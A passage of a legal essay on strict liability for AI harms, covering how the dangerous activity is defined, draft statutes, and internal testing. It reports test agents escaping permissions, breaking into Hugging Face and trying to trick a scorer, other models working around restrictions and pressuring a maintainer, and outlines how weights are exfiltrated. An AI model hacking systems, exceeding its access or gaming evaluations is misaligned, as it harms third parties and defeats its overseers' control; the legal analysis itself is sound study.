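Suppose a university laboratory uses M to design a harmless virus for vaccine research. The virus turns out to be far more contagious than anyone expected, and it escapes and kills 60 people outside the laboratory. The laboratory followed every containment rule. D had trained M with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and tested it thoroughly before selling access to it.

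The victims' families could accurately describe the dangerous activity in at least four ways. "Using AI" describes what the laboratory did. The other three, "offering a general-purpose model", "training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP" and "releasing a model able to design pathogens", describe what D did, if releasing includes selling access. The table gives a rough estimate of how well each description would meet the Restatement tests.

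| Description | Degree of risk | Does the risk survive reasonable care? | Common usage? | Value to the community | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Tiny for most uses | Rarely | Yes | Enormous | Fails |
| Offering a general-purpose model | Low per customer, higher across millions of customers | Sometimes | Disputed | Very high | Probably fails |
| Training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Low during training, higher if later harm counts | Disputed | No | High but hard to measure | Uncertain |
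| Releasing a model able to design pathogens | Possibly rare accidents, but very severe ones | Probably, since nobody can predict all its designs | Not yet | Mixed, since it helps vaccine research too | Best chance of passing |

The value column matters only under the Second Restatement, and a "yes" on common usage defeats a claim outright only under the Third.

Much of the difference in risk depends on what the judge divides the number of accidents by. Suppose a billion people use AI, and it causes 20 accidents like this one in a year even though everyone is careful. That is one accident for every 50 million users, which few judges would call a highly significant risk. If 40 companies offer general-purpose models, the same 20 accidents are one for every two companies. If only five companies have released a model able to design pathogens, the rate is four per company. These rates aren't strictly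 comparable, because one company may have hundreds of millions of customers, but neither Restatement specifies which unit to use.

The families can narrow the description only so far. "Releasing a model that will design a contagious virus by mistake" would pass any test of risk, but only because it describes the accident. Driving would pass too if it were described as "driving into pedestrians". The description has to identify conduct that D could have recognised as dangerous beforehand.

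A very broad description of the activity makes the legal test hard to meet. A judge applying either Restatement would struggle to impose across-the-board strict liability for AI, because "using AI" includes low-risk uses such as spell-checking as well as high-risk ones such as virology. A legislature could enact such a rule, though *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises the growing support for it among tort scholars.

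### Dangerous activities and dangerous substances

A railway accident led to the best-known judicial discussion of this problem. In January 1979, the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid, into a leased tank car in Louisiana, bound for New Jersey. Workers in a switching yard just south of Chicago saw liquid pouring from an outlet with a broken lid. About a quarter of the load leaked, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours. The state ordered the railroad that ran the yard to clean up, and the work cost the railroad about $981,000. The railroad sued Cyanamid, and the trial judge held the company strictly liable.

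In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, applying Illinois law, reversed that decision. Judge Richard Posner wrote that abnormal dangerousness is "a property not of substances, but of activities". The activity he examined was transporting acrylonitrile by rail through populated areas. Acrylonitrile does not eat through a well-maintained valve, so the car must have leaked because somebody failed to maintain or inspect it. Reasonable care would have prevented the leak, and negligence law could deal with it.

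Posner looked at shipping because the railroad was suing Cyanamid over a spill in transit, which making the chemical had not caused. He also thought that a manufacturer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when others handle it. He doubted that the railroad's theory could be limited to acrylonitrile, which ranked only 53rd in danger on a list of 125 hazardous materials that railroads carried in large volumes. Strict liability might have encouraged shippers to avoid Chicago, but the main lines run through big cities, and a detour would have been longer and perhaps on worse track.

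On this approach, showing that M is dangerous isn't enough. The title of Porcaro's article calls advanced AI itself ultrahazardous, but his proposal names an activity, "testing or using an AI model". Limiting that activity to advanced models helps, but it still includes a great many harmless uses.

The decision is bad for a plaintiff who wants training to be the activity, since D's training run is as far from the laboratory accident as Cyanamid's factory was from the leak. But Posner thought there would be an argument for holding manufacturers strictly liable for accidents in transit if they could make a less hazardous chemical that would do the same job. Nobody had suggested that Cyanamid could. D may be able to make a less hazardous model by leaving detailed virology out of M's training data, and most of its customers would never notice.

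### Narrowing by stage

Defining the activity as a single stage, such as training or release, makes it less common but not necessarily more dangerous. Few companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, which helps the families argue that the activity is not in common usage. But the virus escaped long after training had ended, and the risk is small if the judge counts only what happens during the run. Counting everything M does afterwards makes the risk larger, but D will object that the activity is then no longer just training.

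Weil avoids part of this difficulty by naming training and deployment together. In a reply to a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, he quoted his paper's prediction that the main dispute under the Third Restatement will be whether the risk stays "highly significant" despite reasonable care. He thinks the evidence supports answering yes, but does not expect judges to reach that answer by mechanically applying existing doctrine.

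He thinks courts should extend the doctrine if they are persuaded that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction. That could be of limited help to plaintiffs in ordinary lawsuits. If a judge classified the activity by its risk of extinction, the defendant could argue that strict liability did not cover a different kind of harm, such as the deletion of a freight company's shipping records. The laboratory accident would be easier to bring under the doctrine, because a worse version of the same virus might threaten everyone.

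### Narrowing by capability

A definition of the activity can also specify what the model is able to do. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which announces a talk by Weil, describes a framework that pairs strict liability with insurance requirements that "scale with potentially dangerous model capabilities". The required amount of insurance can rise gradually as models become more dangerous, whereas strict liability either applies or does not.

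Henson would assess each AI tool separately and count only injuries to people, land or personal property. She would also revise the Second Restatement's test by dropping the factors for common usage and place and giving weight to the inability of AI's creators to foresee what it will do. She cites early nuclear power as a precedent. But unpredictability alone is a poor guide to danger, since a model that writes strange poems can be unpredictable without harming anyone, and a model that reliably designs pathogens on request is dangerous.

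Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary is hard to draw, and he compares three models to show why. The most dangerous can carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, in a way that could kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars in damage. The second can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and the third only in simple code. He sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities. Releasing a more dangerous model creates more risk, so it needs more caution and a better justification, and courts assess both directly under negligence law.

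This objection would also count against much of the existing doctrine. There is no deep difference in kind between a firecracker and a hundred pounds of dynamite, but judges can still treat blasting as abnormally dangerous. Similarly, a court dealing with an AI attack on a power grid would not have to decide how to treat simple code.

His point about benefits is harder to answer. If many models can already attack computer networks, publishing another one may help defenders more than attackers, who have alternatives. A jury could take that into account under negligence, but under strict liability D would pay for every attack its model made possible, even if publishing it had prevented more attacks than it caused.

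### Could developers' own thresholds draw the line?

Several developers already publish safety frameworks that set out which capabilities require stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, had two levels. A model reached "High" in biology if it gave novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reached "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help.

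The cyber thresholds would separate most of Ramakrishnan's examples. A model was at least "High" if it could automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it could automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model that could only spot errors in simple code was below both levels. A legislature could copy such a threshold into a statute, so that D would know before release whether M met it.

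These thresholds would work less well as a test for liability than as a trigger for safeguards. The company applies them to its own model, has a lot of discretion in interpreting them, and can rewrite the framework that contains them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. If crossing it had also meant strict liability, Anthropic would have had a reason to wait for firmer evidence, or not to look for it.

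Government testing would reduce this problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Those evaluators could decide whether a model had crossed a statutory threshold.

Even a reliable classification would not settle whether an activity meets the test in the Restatements, which depends on how much risk is left after everyone takes care. A capability threshold measures what a model could do. D might have a "High" model with safeguards that almost never fail. Meeting the threshold would then be good evidence that an accident could be severe, but weak evidence that care can't prevent one.

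### Narrowing by harm

The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act limits liability by the size of the harm: 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over twelve months. The infrastructure category has no number, so a judge would have to decide how much disruption is "significant".

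The 60 deaths in the laboratory accident would not be enough on their own. But if D's other models caused 40 more deaths within the same twelve months, all 100 families could sue. A family's claim could therefore depend on unrelated accidents, and its lawyer might not know for months whether the family had a claim under the Act.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress sets a different threshold, though for blocking models rather than for deciding who pays for harm. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The laboratory accident would exceed that threshold.

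The ARCH Act also defines capability by harm, since a frontier model must be capable of causing a catastrophe of this size. After a catastrophe, that condition excludes little, because a model that caused one was capable of it. The bill could even cover Ramakrishnan's e-mail example. Sending e-mails is an ordinary ability, but if D's model helped a criminal send malware that shut down a regional hospital network, the result might be a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. D would have to argue that its part in the attack was too remote.

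The bill excludes models built and used only for "a single, well-defined task within a constrained operational environment", but it does so by saying that such a model is not a "high-capability AI model". It does not define that term, and its main liability clause refers instead to a "frontier AI model". The drafters probably meant the same thing by both.

Nuclear law has a similar threshold. Henson explains that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear operators must give up their defences when an accident counts as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then have to prove only that the accident caused their losses. The threshold has proved hard to meet. In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor, did not qualify.

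Harm can also be judged by the kind of loss instead of the amount. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would ask what risk is left after precautions, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Enterprise liability makes a business pay for the harm its operations cause, whether or not it was careful. He would not apply it to AI financial advice, because the remaining risk there is market risk, which hits many customers at once and no insurer can cover. Since M gives both financial advice and laboratory advice, Logue's approach could make D strictly liable for one and not the other, a distinction that is lost if both are put under a single label such as "offering a general-purpose model".

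### Unintended actions against other people

Recent proposals define the harm by how it happened and who suffered it. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its three sponsors published an outline in November 2026. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentioned civil penalties, which a company pays to the government, but not compensation for victims. The month before, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

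Rhode Island's 2025 bill, S 358, works out the idea in more detail. The sponsors presented it and a House bill, H 5224, as one measure (Rhode Island General Assembly, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). H 5224 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and many models derived from them (Rhode Island General Assembly, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, 2025). The developer is strictly liable only to people who were not using the model. The model's conduct must also be something that would be a tort or a crime if a sane adult did it, and that no user or modifier intended or could reasonably have anticipated.

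D's liability under this bill would depend on how well M acted, however careful D had been. D could escape liability by proving that M had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. For example, D would owe nothing for a car crash in which M hit a child who had run out from behind a van if a careful human driver would have hit the child too. For acts that require a state of mind, such as theft, the bill presumes that M had whatever state of mind a person acting the same way would have had. D could try to rebut that presumption, but not by arguing that an AI system has no mind.

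The families in the laboratory accident would probably lose under this bill, unless a competent virologist would have noticed that the design was dangerous. The freight company whose records C's agent deleted would have a better case, because a person who logged in with someone else's password and wiped the files would probably have committed a tort or a crime. The bill also sets no minimum loss. D's best reply would be that C could have anticipated trouble when it left passwords on the shared drive.

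The conditions in the Rhode Island bill have much the same effect as the Third Restatement's "all actors" test. Of the 1,000 injuries in the earlier example, the bill would exclude nearly all of the 980 that malicious or careless users helped to cause, and would cover most of the other 20. Strict liability would therefore apply mainly to the risk that remains even when others take care, and a judge would not have to decide whether AI development as a whole is abnormally dangerous.

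The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed H 5224 because the original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how a deployer uses its model. This objection is fair for misuse, but the bill already excluded most misuse. The objection is weaker when a model misbehaves in a way the deployer could not have anticipated either, since the deployer had no better chance of preventing it.

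A Senate committee held S 358 for further study on 18 March 2025, and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead from 20 June. In February 2026, House members introduced a successor, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It covers far more AI because it has no compute threshold and lets users sue as well as bystanders. It also gives developers more protection, because D would have a complete defence, even to an ordinary negligence claim, if M met the human standard of care. BillTrack50 records that a committee held this bill for further study too, on 26 March 2026.

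### Which activity is common?

Much of the disagreement about common usage comes from people describing different activities. Weil writes that training and deploying frontier models are "clearly not activities of common usage, at least with current technology", because they require so much computing. This is convincing for training above 10²⁶ FLOP but less so for deployment, since a model that only one company could afford to build may have hundreds of millions of users.

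OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, so "using AI" is a common activity, but that number doesn't directly measure how common training is. "Offering a general-purpose model" is an intermediate case, because few companies do it, but D's lawyers would compare a popular chatbot to Shavell's gas pipes.

Ramakrishnan argues that dangerous capabilities will spread as more developers, including some outside the United States, learn to build models that have them. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who predicted in April 2026 that open-source Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. This spread matters mainly for descriptions of the activity that name a capability. If reaching that capability comes to require less computing, models able to attack networks or design pathogens could become more common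 while training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP remained rare.

Even so, an increase from five companies to fifty would not make the activity common in the ordinary legal sense. The Second Restatement's commentary treats work with high explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people do it, although much construction depends on it. Ramakrishnan's argument becomes much stronger if "releasing" includes republishing someone else's open model with a few changes, which a hobbyist can do from home. A plaintiff relying on capability would therefore do better to define the activity so that it covers only developers that built the dangerous capability themselves.

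## Harm done before any release: internal use and experiments

If a model injures a stranger while its developer is still keeping it in-house, the developer would be strictly liable under a rule that starts at training, but the stranger would have to prove negligence under a rule that starts at release.

### Why a model can hurt outsiders before release

D has to use M before release to find out what M can do. OpenAI tests its models' hacking ability partly to decide which safeguards they will need, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Developers also have unreleased models write software and run experiments. In this work, as in reinforcement learning, M's actions can reach other people's systems.

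M can be more dangerous at this stage than after release. In a hacking test, D makes M less likely to refuse, because the test can't measure how well M hacks if M won't try. D may also give M more computing time per problem than any customer can buy. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The people at risk have no contract with D and usually don't know about the test.

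### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Some agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how extensive the activity had been, and OpenAI soon resumed its cybersecurity tests.

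Those tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Between 8 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for its internal messaging. Most of these agents were running an internal prototype. The others were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's most powerful public model by the time it disclosed the incident. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other services.

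OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They counted about 700 agents that had joined the attack. According to Forlini, the two organisations concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed the four other accounts and said it had never intended to release the prototype, which it had since deactivated. In August it published a full report, in which it concluded that its current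 monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

Other incidents came to light later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Anthropic's models had breached three companies' systems since April and that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test.

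### Who would be liable to Hugging Face?

Under a training rule that covers whatever a model does later, OpenAI would be strictly liable for the July break-in, because it trained both models. A rule limited to harm during training would not cover the break-in, because OpenAI was testing the models by then. It would cover any damage from the May and June training runs, in which agents also reached the internet without permission. There seems little reason for Hugging Face's rights to depend on whether OpenAI was updating the weights at the time, so a legislature that wants to cover internal work should name testing as well as training.

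A public deployment rule would not cover the prototype's intrusion, which was much larger than Sol's, but it could cover the private data that Sol's agents copied, depending on its wording. If OpenAI was already selling Sol when the break-in happened, a rule that made developers liable for everything their released models do would cover the copying. A rule that required the harm to result from offering the model to the public would not, because OpenAI's own staff had started the agents.

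Anthropic has reported harm of the same kind from a model that was already public. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which customers could already use. A statute covering only "unreleased models" would miss this case, so legislation should instead refer to the developer's own use of a model, whether or not the model is on sale.

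An operation rule fits the Hugging Face incident best. OpenAI chose the task, set the computing budget and decided which safeguards to leave off. There was no customer like C to share the blame, so a court would not have to decide whether the developer or the deployer had more control. Products liability would not help, because OpenAI had not sold the copies that did the damage.

Without a statute, Hugging Face would still face two obstacles. One is that its losses may not qualify, since the Restatements cover physical harm to people and property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court refused to treat unwanted e-mails as a trespass to a company's computers because they had not damaged the machines or impaired how they worked. A court might similarly require proof that the agents had damaged Hugging Face's servers, and might not count staff time or copied data as damage.

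The other is that reasonable care might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had to remove some safeguards for the test to work, but monitoring and better isolation would not have stopped it from measuring the models' abilities. This evidence supports a negligence claim but weakens the argument that the risk remains however much care a company takes. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave a lot of risk, though. If one test run in 100 led to an attack without precautions and one in 10,000 with them, a company that did a million runs a year could still expect 100 attacks.

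### The ARCH Act and unreleased models

The ARCH Act would probably not have applied, because the harm was too small. Neither company has reported deaths, injuries or anything near $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face is also hard to describe as critical infrastructure, which the bill defines as systems whose disruption would be debilitating for security, the economy or public health.

Suppose instead that the prototype had shut down a state's hospital networks. The victims would have to fit their claim within the designation clause's phrase "development, training, and release". OpenAI could argue that it had never released the prototype. It could add that the bill's definition of a frontier developer lists "development, training, evaluation, or release", so the drafters saw evaluation as a separate step and left it out of the designation clause. The victims would answer that testing a model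 is an ordinary part of developing it.

The Future of Life Institute's bill requires the harm to be connected to the state, and victims can meet this requirement by showing that a resident suffered the harm or that some of it occurred there. Deployment or sale of the model in the state would also be enough, but it isn't necessary. The bill also rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, which a developer would be most likely to raise after an accident in a test.

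The victims might argue that an escape is a release. US hazardous-waste law defines "release" to include leaking and escaping, and the bill does not define the word. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July 2026, although the company had never offered it to anyone. But the bill elsewhere uses the word for publishing weights, so a judge would probably give it that meaning throughout. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had earlier recommended strict liability for the "development" of the most advanced general-purpose systems, without mentioning release. Using that wording in the bill would have avoided most of this argument.

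### The claims that followed

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he was not pursuing legal action for now and that US law needed to change, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported, and wanted it to release the details of the attack.

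On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, including through its AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST did not ask for damages. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and says it has the right to sue because its staff had to drop other work to deal with the incident. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

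LASST relies on a California statute in force since January 2026. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm, and prevents them from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. None of those verbs requires a release, so they cover internal tests. But the statute only removes a defence, so a plaintiff still needs a separate basis for liability, such as negligence.

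On 12 November four nonprofits sued five AI companies and asked the court to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs challenge the development of some systems and the deployment of others.

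California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. He wants the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI restore money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI responded that the state has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

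None of these three lawsuits relies on strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity. California's complaint describes carelessness, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If that is right, Hugging Face could probably prove a breach of duty under ordinary negligence law, though it might still struggle to recover purely financial losses. Strict liability would matter more to someone harmed by a test that the developer had run carefully.

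Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts would impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that plaintiffs would instead have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Porcaro, by contrast, considers the incident a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity. Internal use easily meets one legal condition for strict liability, that the activity not be in common usage, because very few companies have an unreleased frontier model to use.

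### When an outside body runs the test

Developers often give models to outside evaluators. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with the safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The Institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, the model did not attack less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

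If the maintainer had suffered a loss that the law covers, the choice of rule would have decided which organisation was strictly liable.

| Rule | OpenAI tests its own prototype | The Institute tests Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, including later harm | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Public deployment | Nobody | Nobody, unless giving an evaluator access counts |
| Operation | OpenAI | The Institute, and perhaps Anthropic if it hosted the model |
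| Defective product | Nobody | Nobody, unless Anthropic supplied a defective model commercially |
| ARCH Act, if the harm were catastrophic | OpenAI, if the Act covers unreleased models | Anthropic |

The Institute was running the model much as C runs its agent. It set the task and could have stopped the test. Anthropic had trained the model to behave as it did, but an evaluator that leaves the internet connected takes a risk that the developer may not know about.

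Making the evaluator liable could leave the victim with nothing. Foreign governments, such as Britain's, are immune from most lawsuits in US courts. The US government accepts liability for its employees' negligence, but not strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, as the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic booms from military aircraft. Under the draft federal bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, people harmed by the evaluators' tests could therefore sue the government only for negligence, unless Congress provided otherwise. Private evaluators can be sued, but many are small nonprofits that may be unable to pay large damages.

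The ARCH Act exempts independent evaluators, as it does deployers. D could not pass the cost to them by contract, and the bill allows developers to recover shares only from one another. If an evaluator carelessly connected M to a power grid, D could owe the victims all of the damages. D would naturally respond by giving outsiders a weaker model or insisting that tests run without internet access. Cutting off internet access would be a sensible precaution in most tests, but using a weaker model would make the evaluation less informative. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting D recover from negligent evaluators and requiring evaluators to carry insurance.

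### Would strict liability discourage safety testing?

A developer that has to pay for every accident during testing may run fewer tests, including ones that would have revealed a danger before release. Whether it does depends on what else the rule covers.

Suppose a hacking test is expected to cause $1 million in harm to outsiders. It also has a one-in-five chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause $30 million in harm after release, so it prevents $6 million in expected harm. Assume that victims collect full compensation under strict liability but only a tenth of it on average under negligence, because fault is hard to prove.

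If strict liability covers both testing and release, the test adds $1 million to D's expected costs and saves $6 million, so D runs it. If strict liability covers only testing, the test still costs D $1 million but saves only $600,000, so D skips it. If it covers only release, D runs the test but has little reason to run it safely. Monitoring that costs $200,000 and cuts the expected harm from the test to $100,000 would be well worth having but would save D only $90,000.

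The objection is therefore strong if the rule covers only experiments, but weak if it also covers what the model does later. Even under the broader rule, it remains strong for outside evaluators, who would pay for accidents but save nothing when a released model turns out safer. It also applies to research on models the developer never means to sell, since there would be no later liability to reduce.

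Tort law has not exempted experiments with dangerous things from strict liability. In *Berg v. Reaction Motors* (1962), New Jersey's highest court held a company strictly liable for damage to nearby homes from rocket engine tests. A California appeals court took the same view of a rocket-motor test in *Smith v. Lockheed Propulsion* (1967). The companies had to pay their neighbours even though the tests were useful and were run partly to learn how the engines behaved. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a rocket engine shakes the ground every time it fires, while most tests of AI models affect nobody outside the company. That difference is relevant to whether AI testing is dangerous enough for strict liability, but it doesn't make a good purpose an excuse.

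Liability could also discourage disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny, much of LASST's account comes from OpenAI's own technical report and the one by METR and Redwood Research. Other developers may decide to publish less. Strict liability would make some admissions less damaging than they are under negligence, because it would no longer matter in court that a company had missed a warning in May. But the company would still have a reason to hide that its agents were responsible, and Hugging Face had not worked out whose agents were responsible when it announced the break-in. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, but they could do that only after OpenAI had come forward.

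### How existing statutes treat internal use

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. But the law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes doing so mainly for development or evaluation. A strict liability statute that borrowed this definition would therefore not cover OpenAI's prototype or a model lent to an evaluator.

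SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. A loss of control is a reportable critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face incident caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. That category excludes deception in an evaluation designed to produce it. The exclusion probably would not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But the company could dispute whether the incident showed a materially higher risk.

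New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now largely follows California's approach and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 defined deployment more broadly, to include a developer's own use of its model but not training or evaluation. Under that definition, D would have deployed M by having it write company software, but not by running the test that led to the break-in.

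The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. According to its recitals, the duties on general-purpose models also do not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. The Act could therefore not apply at all to a prototype that damaged only another company's servers, though D would find it harder to rely on the recital if its agents had taken personal data.

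## Stolen or leaked model weights

T, the thief who copied M's weights while they were secret, might use the copy to sabotage a town's water supply and make hundreds of people ill. T would be liable, but T may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, so the victims would seek compensation from D.

A training rule that covers later harm would make D strictly liable. A legislature could also name possession as the covered activity, so that whoever stores the weights of a dangerous model is liable if they are stolen or leaked. The two rules differ when T steals the weights from someone other than D. If D had lent them to an outside tester and T stole them from the tester, D would be liable under the training rule and the tester under the possession rule.

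Rules based on release or public deployment do not cover the theft, because D neither released the weights nor sold T access. Products liability does not cover it either. Without a strict liability rule that covers the theft, the victims would have to prove negligence, including that better protection would have stopped T.

### How weights get out

In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA model and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Arnold (2023), in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, cites the leak as evidence that security norms are too weak. Meta had already sent copies out, so nobody had to break into its computers. A court applying a release rule to such a leak would have to decide whether giving copies to selected researchers was itself a release.

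A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it over a 1 gigabit per second connection takes about four and a half hours. One defence is to cap the rate at which data can leave the machines. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Without such controls, the copying might never be noticed, because it leaves the original in place.

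In a 2024 report, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and judged that developers could not yet keep out the most capable state hackers. If RAND is right, D could take every reasonable precaution and still lose M.

### Stored explosives and stored anthrax

The companies in the Anchorage explosion argued that the thieves' deliberate act was a superseding cause, a later event so unexpected that it ends the defendant's responsibility. The Supreme Court of Alaska disagreed. The companies knew that intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before, so it was not "highly extraordinary" that thieves would blow one up to hide a theft. The court also reasoned that an explosion at the storage site was exactly the harm that storing explosives threatens. The companies had created the risk for their own business, so they had to bear the loss even if they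 could not have foreseen the details.

In an Indiana case, about forty sticks of dynamite disappeared from a stone company's plant in Kentucky. About three weeks after the company reported the theft, an explosion at a house roughly a hundred miles away killed a twelve-year-old boy and injured his father and brother. A government chemist found that the residue matched the company's dynamite. Indiana's highest court held that judges must decide case by case whether storing dynamite is ultrahazardous, and it upheld judgment for the company, according to Casebriefs' *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co*, a summary for law students.

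Anthrax resembles model weights more closely than dynamite does, because a thief can make more of it. In 2001, Robert Stevens died after inhaling anthrax from a letter sent to his workplace in Florida. His widow sued the federal government and Battelle, a private research institute, alleging that the anthrax had come from one of their laboratories. She said samples had been missing from an army laboratory in Maryland as early as 1992. The defendants replied that they had no duty to protect a stranger from a criminal they could not control.

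In *United States of America v. Stevens*, Anstead (2008) wrote for Florida's highest court that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to prevent its "unauthorized interception and dissemination". The duty becomes more demanding as the risk grows. The widow still had to prove that the laboratories had been careless and that this had caused her husband's death. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million.

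*Stevens* is not a precedent for strict liability, because the widow had conceded that she could not bring such a claim against the government and the majority treated the case as one about negligence. Justice Wells, dissenting, thought the rule for ultrahazardous activities should govern, but he would have limited it to people the laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed. If T used M against a distant town, its residents would have trouble fitting that description. They would do better under the majority's approach if they could prove that D's security was careless. Ramakrishnan cites *Stevens* for the point that courts often refuse to excuse the owner of a stolen dangerous object when the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe.

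### The thief's deliberate act

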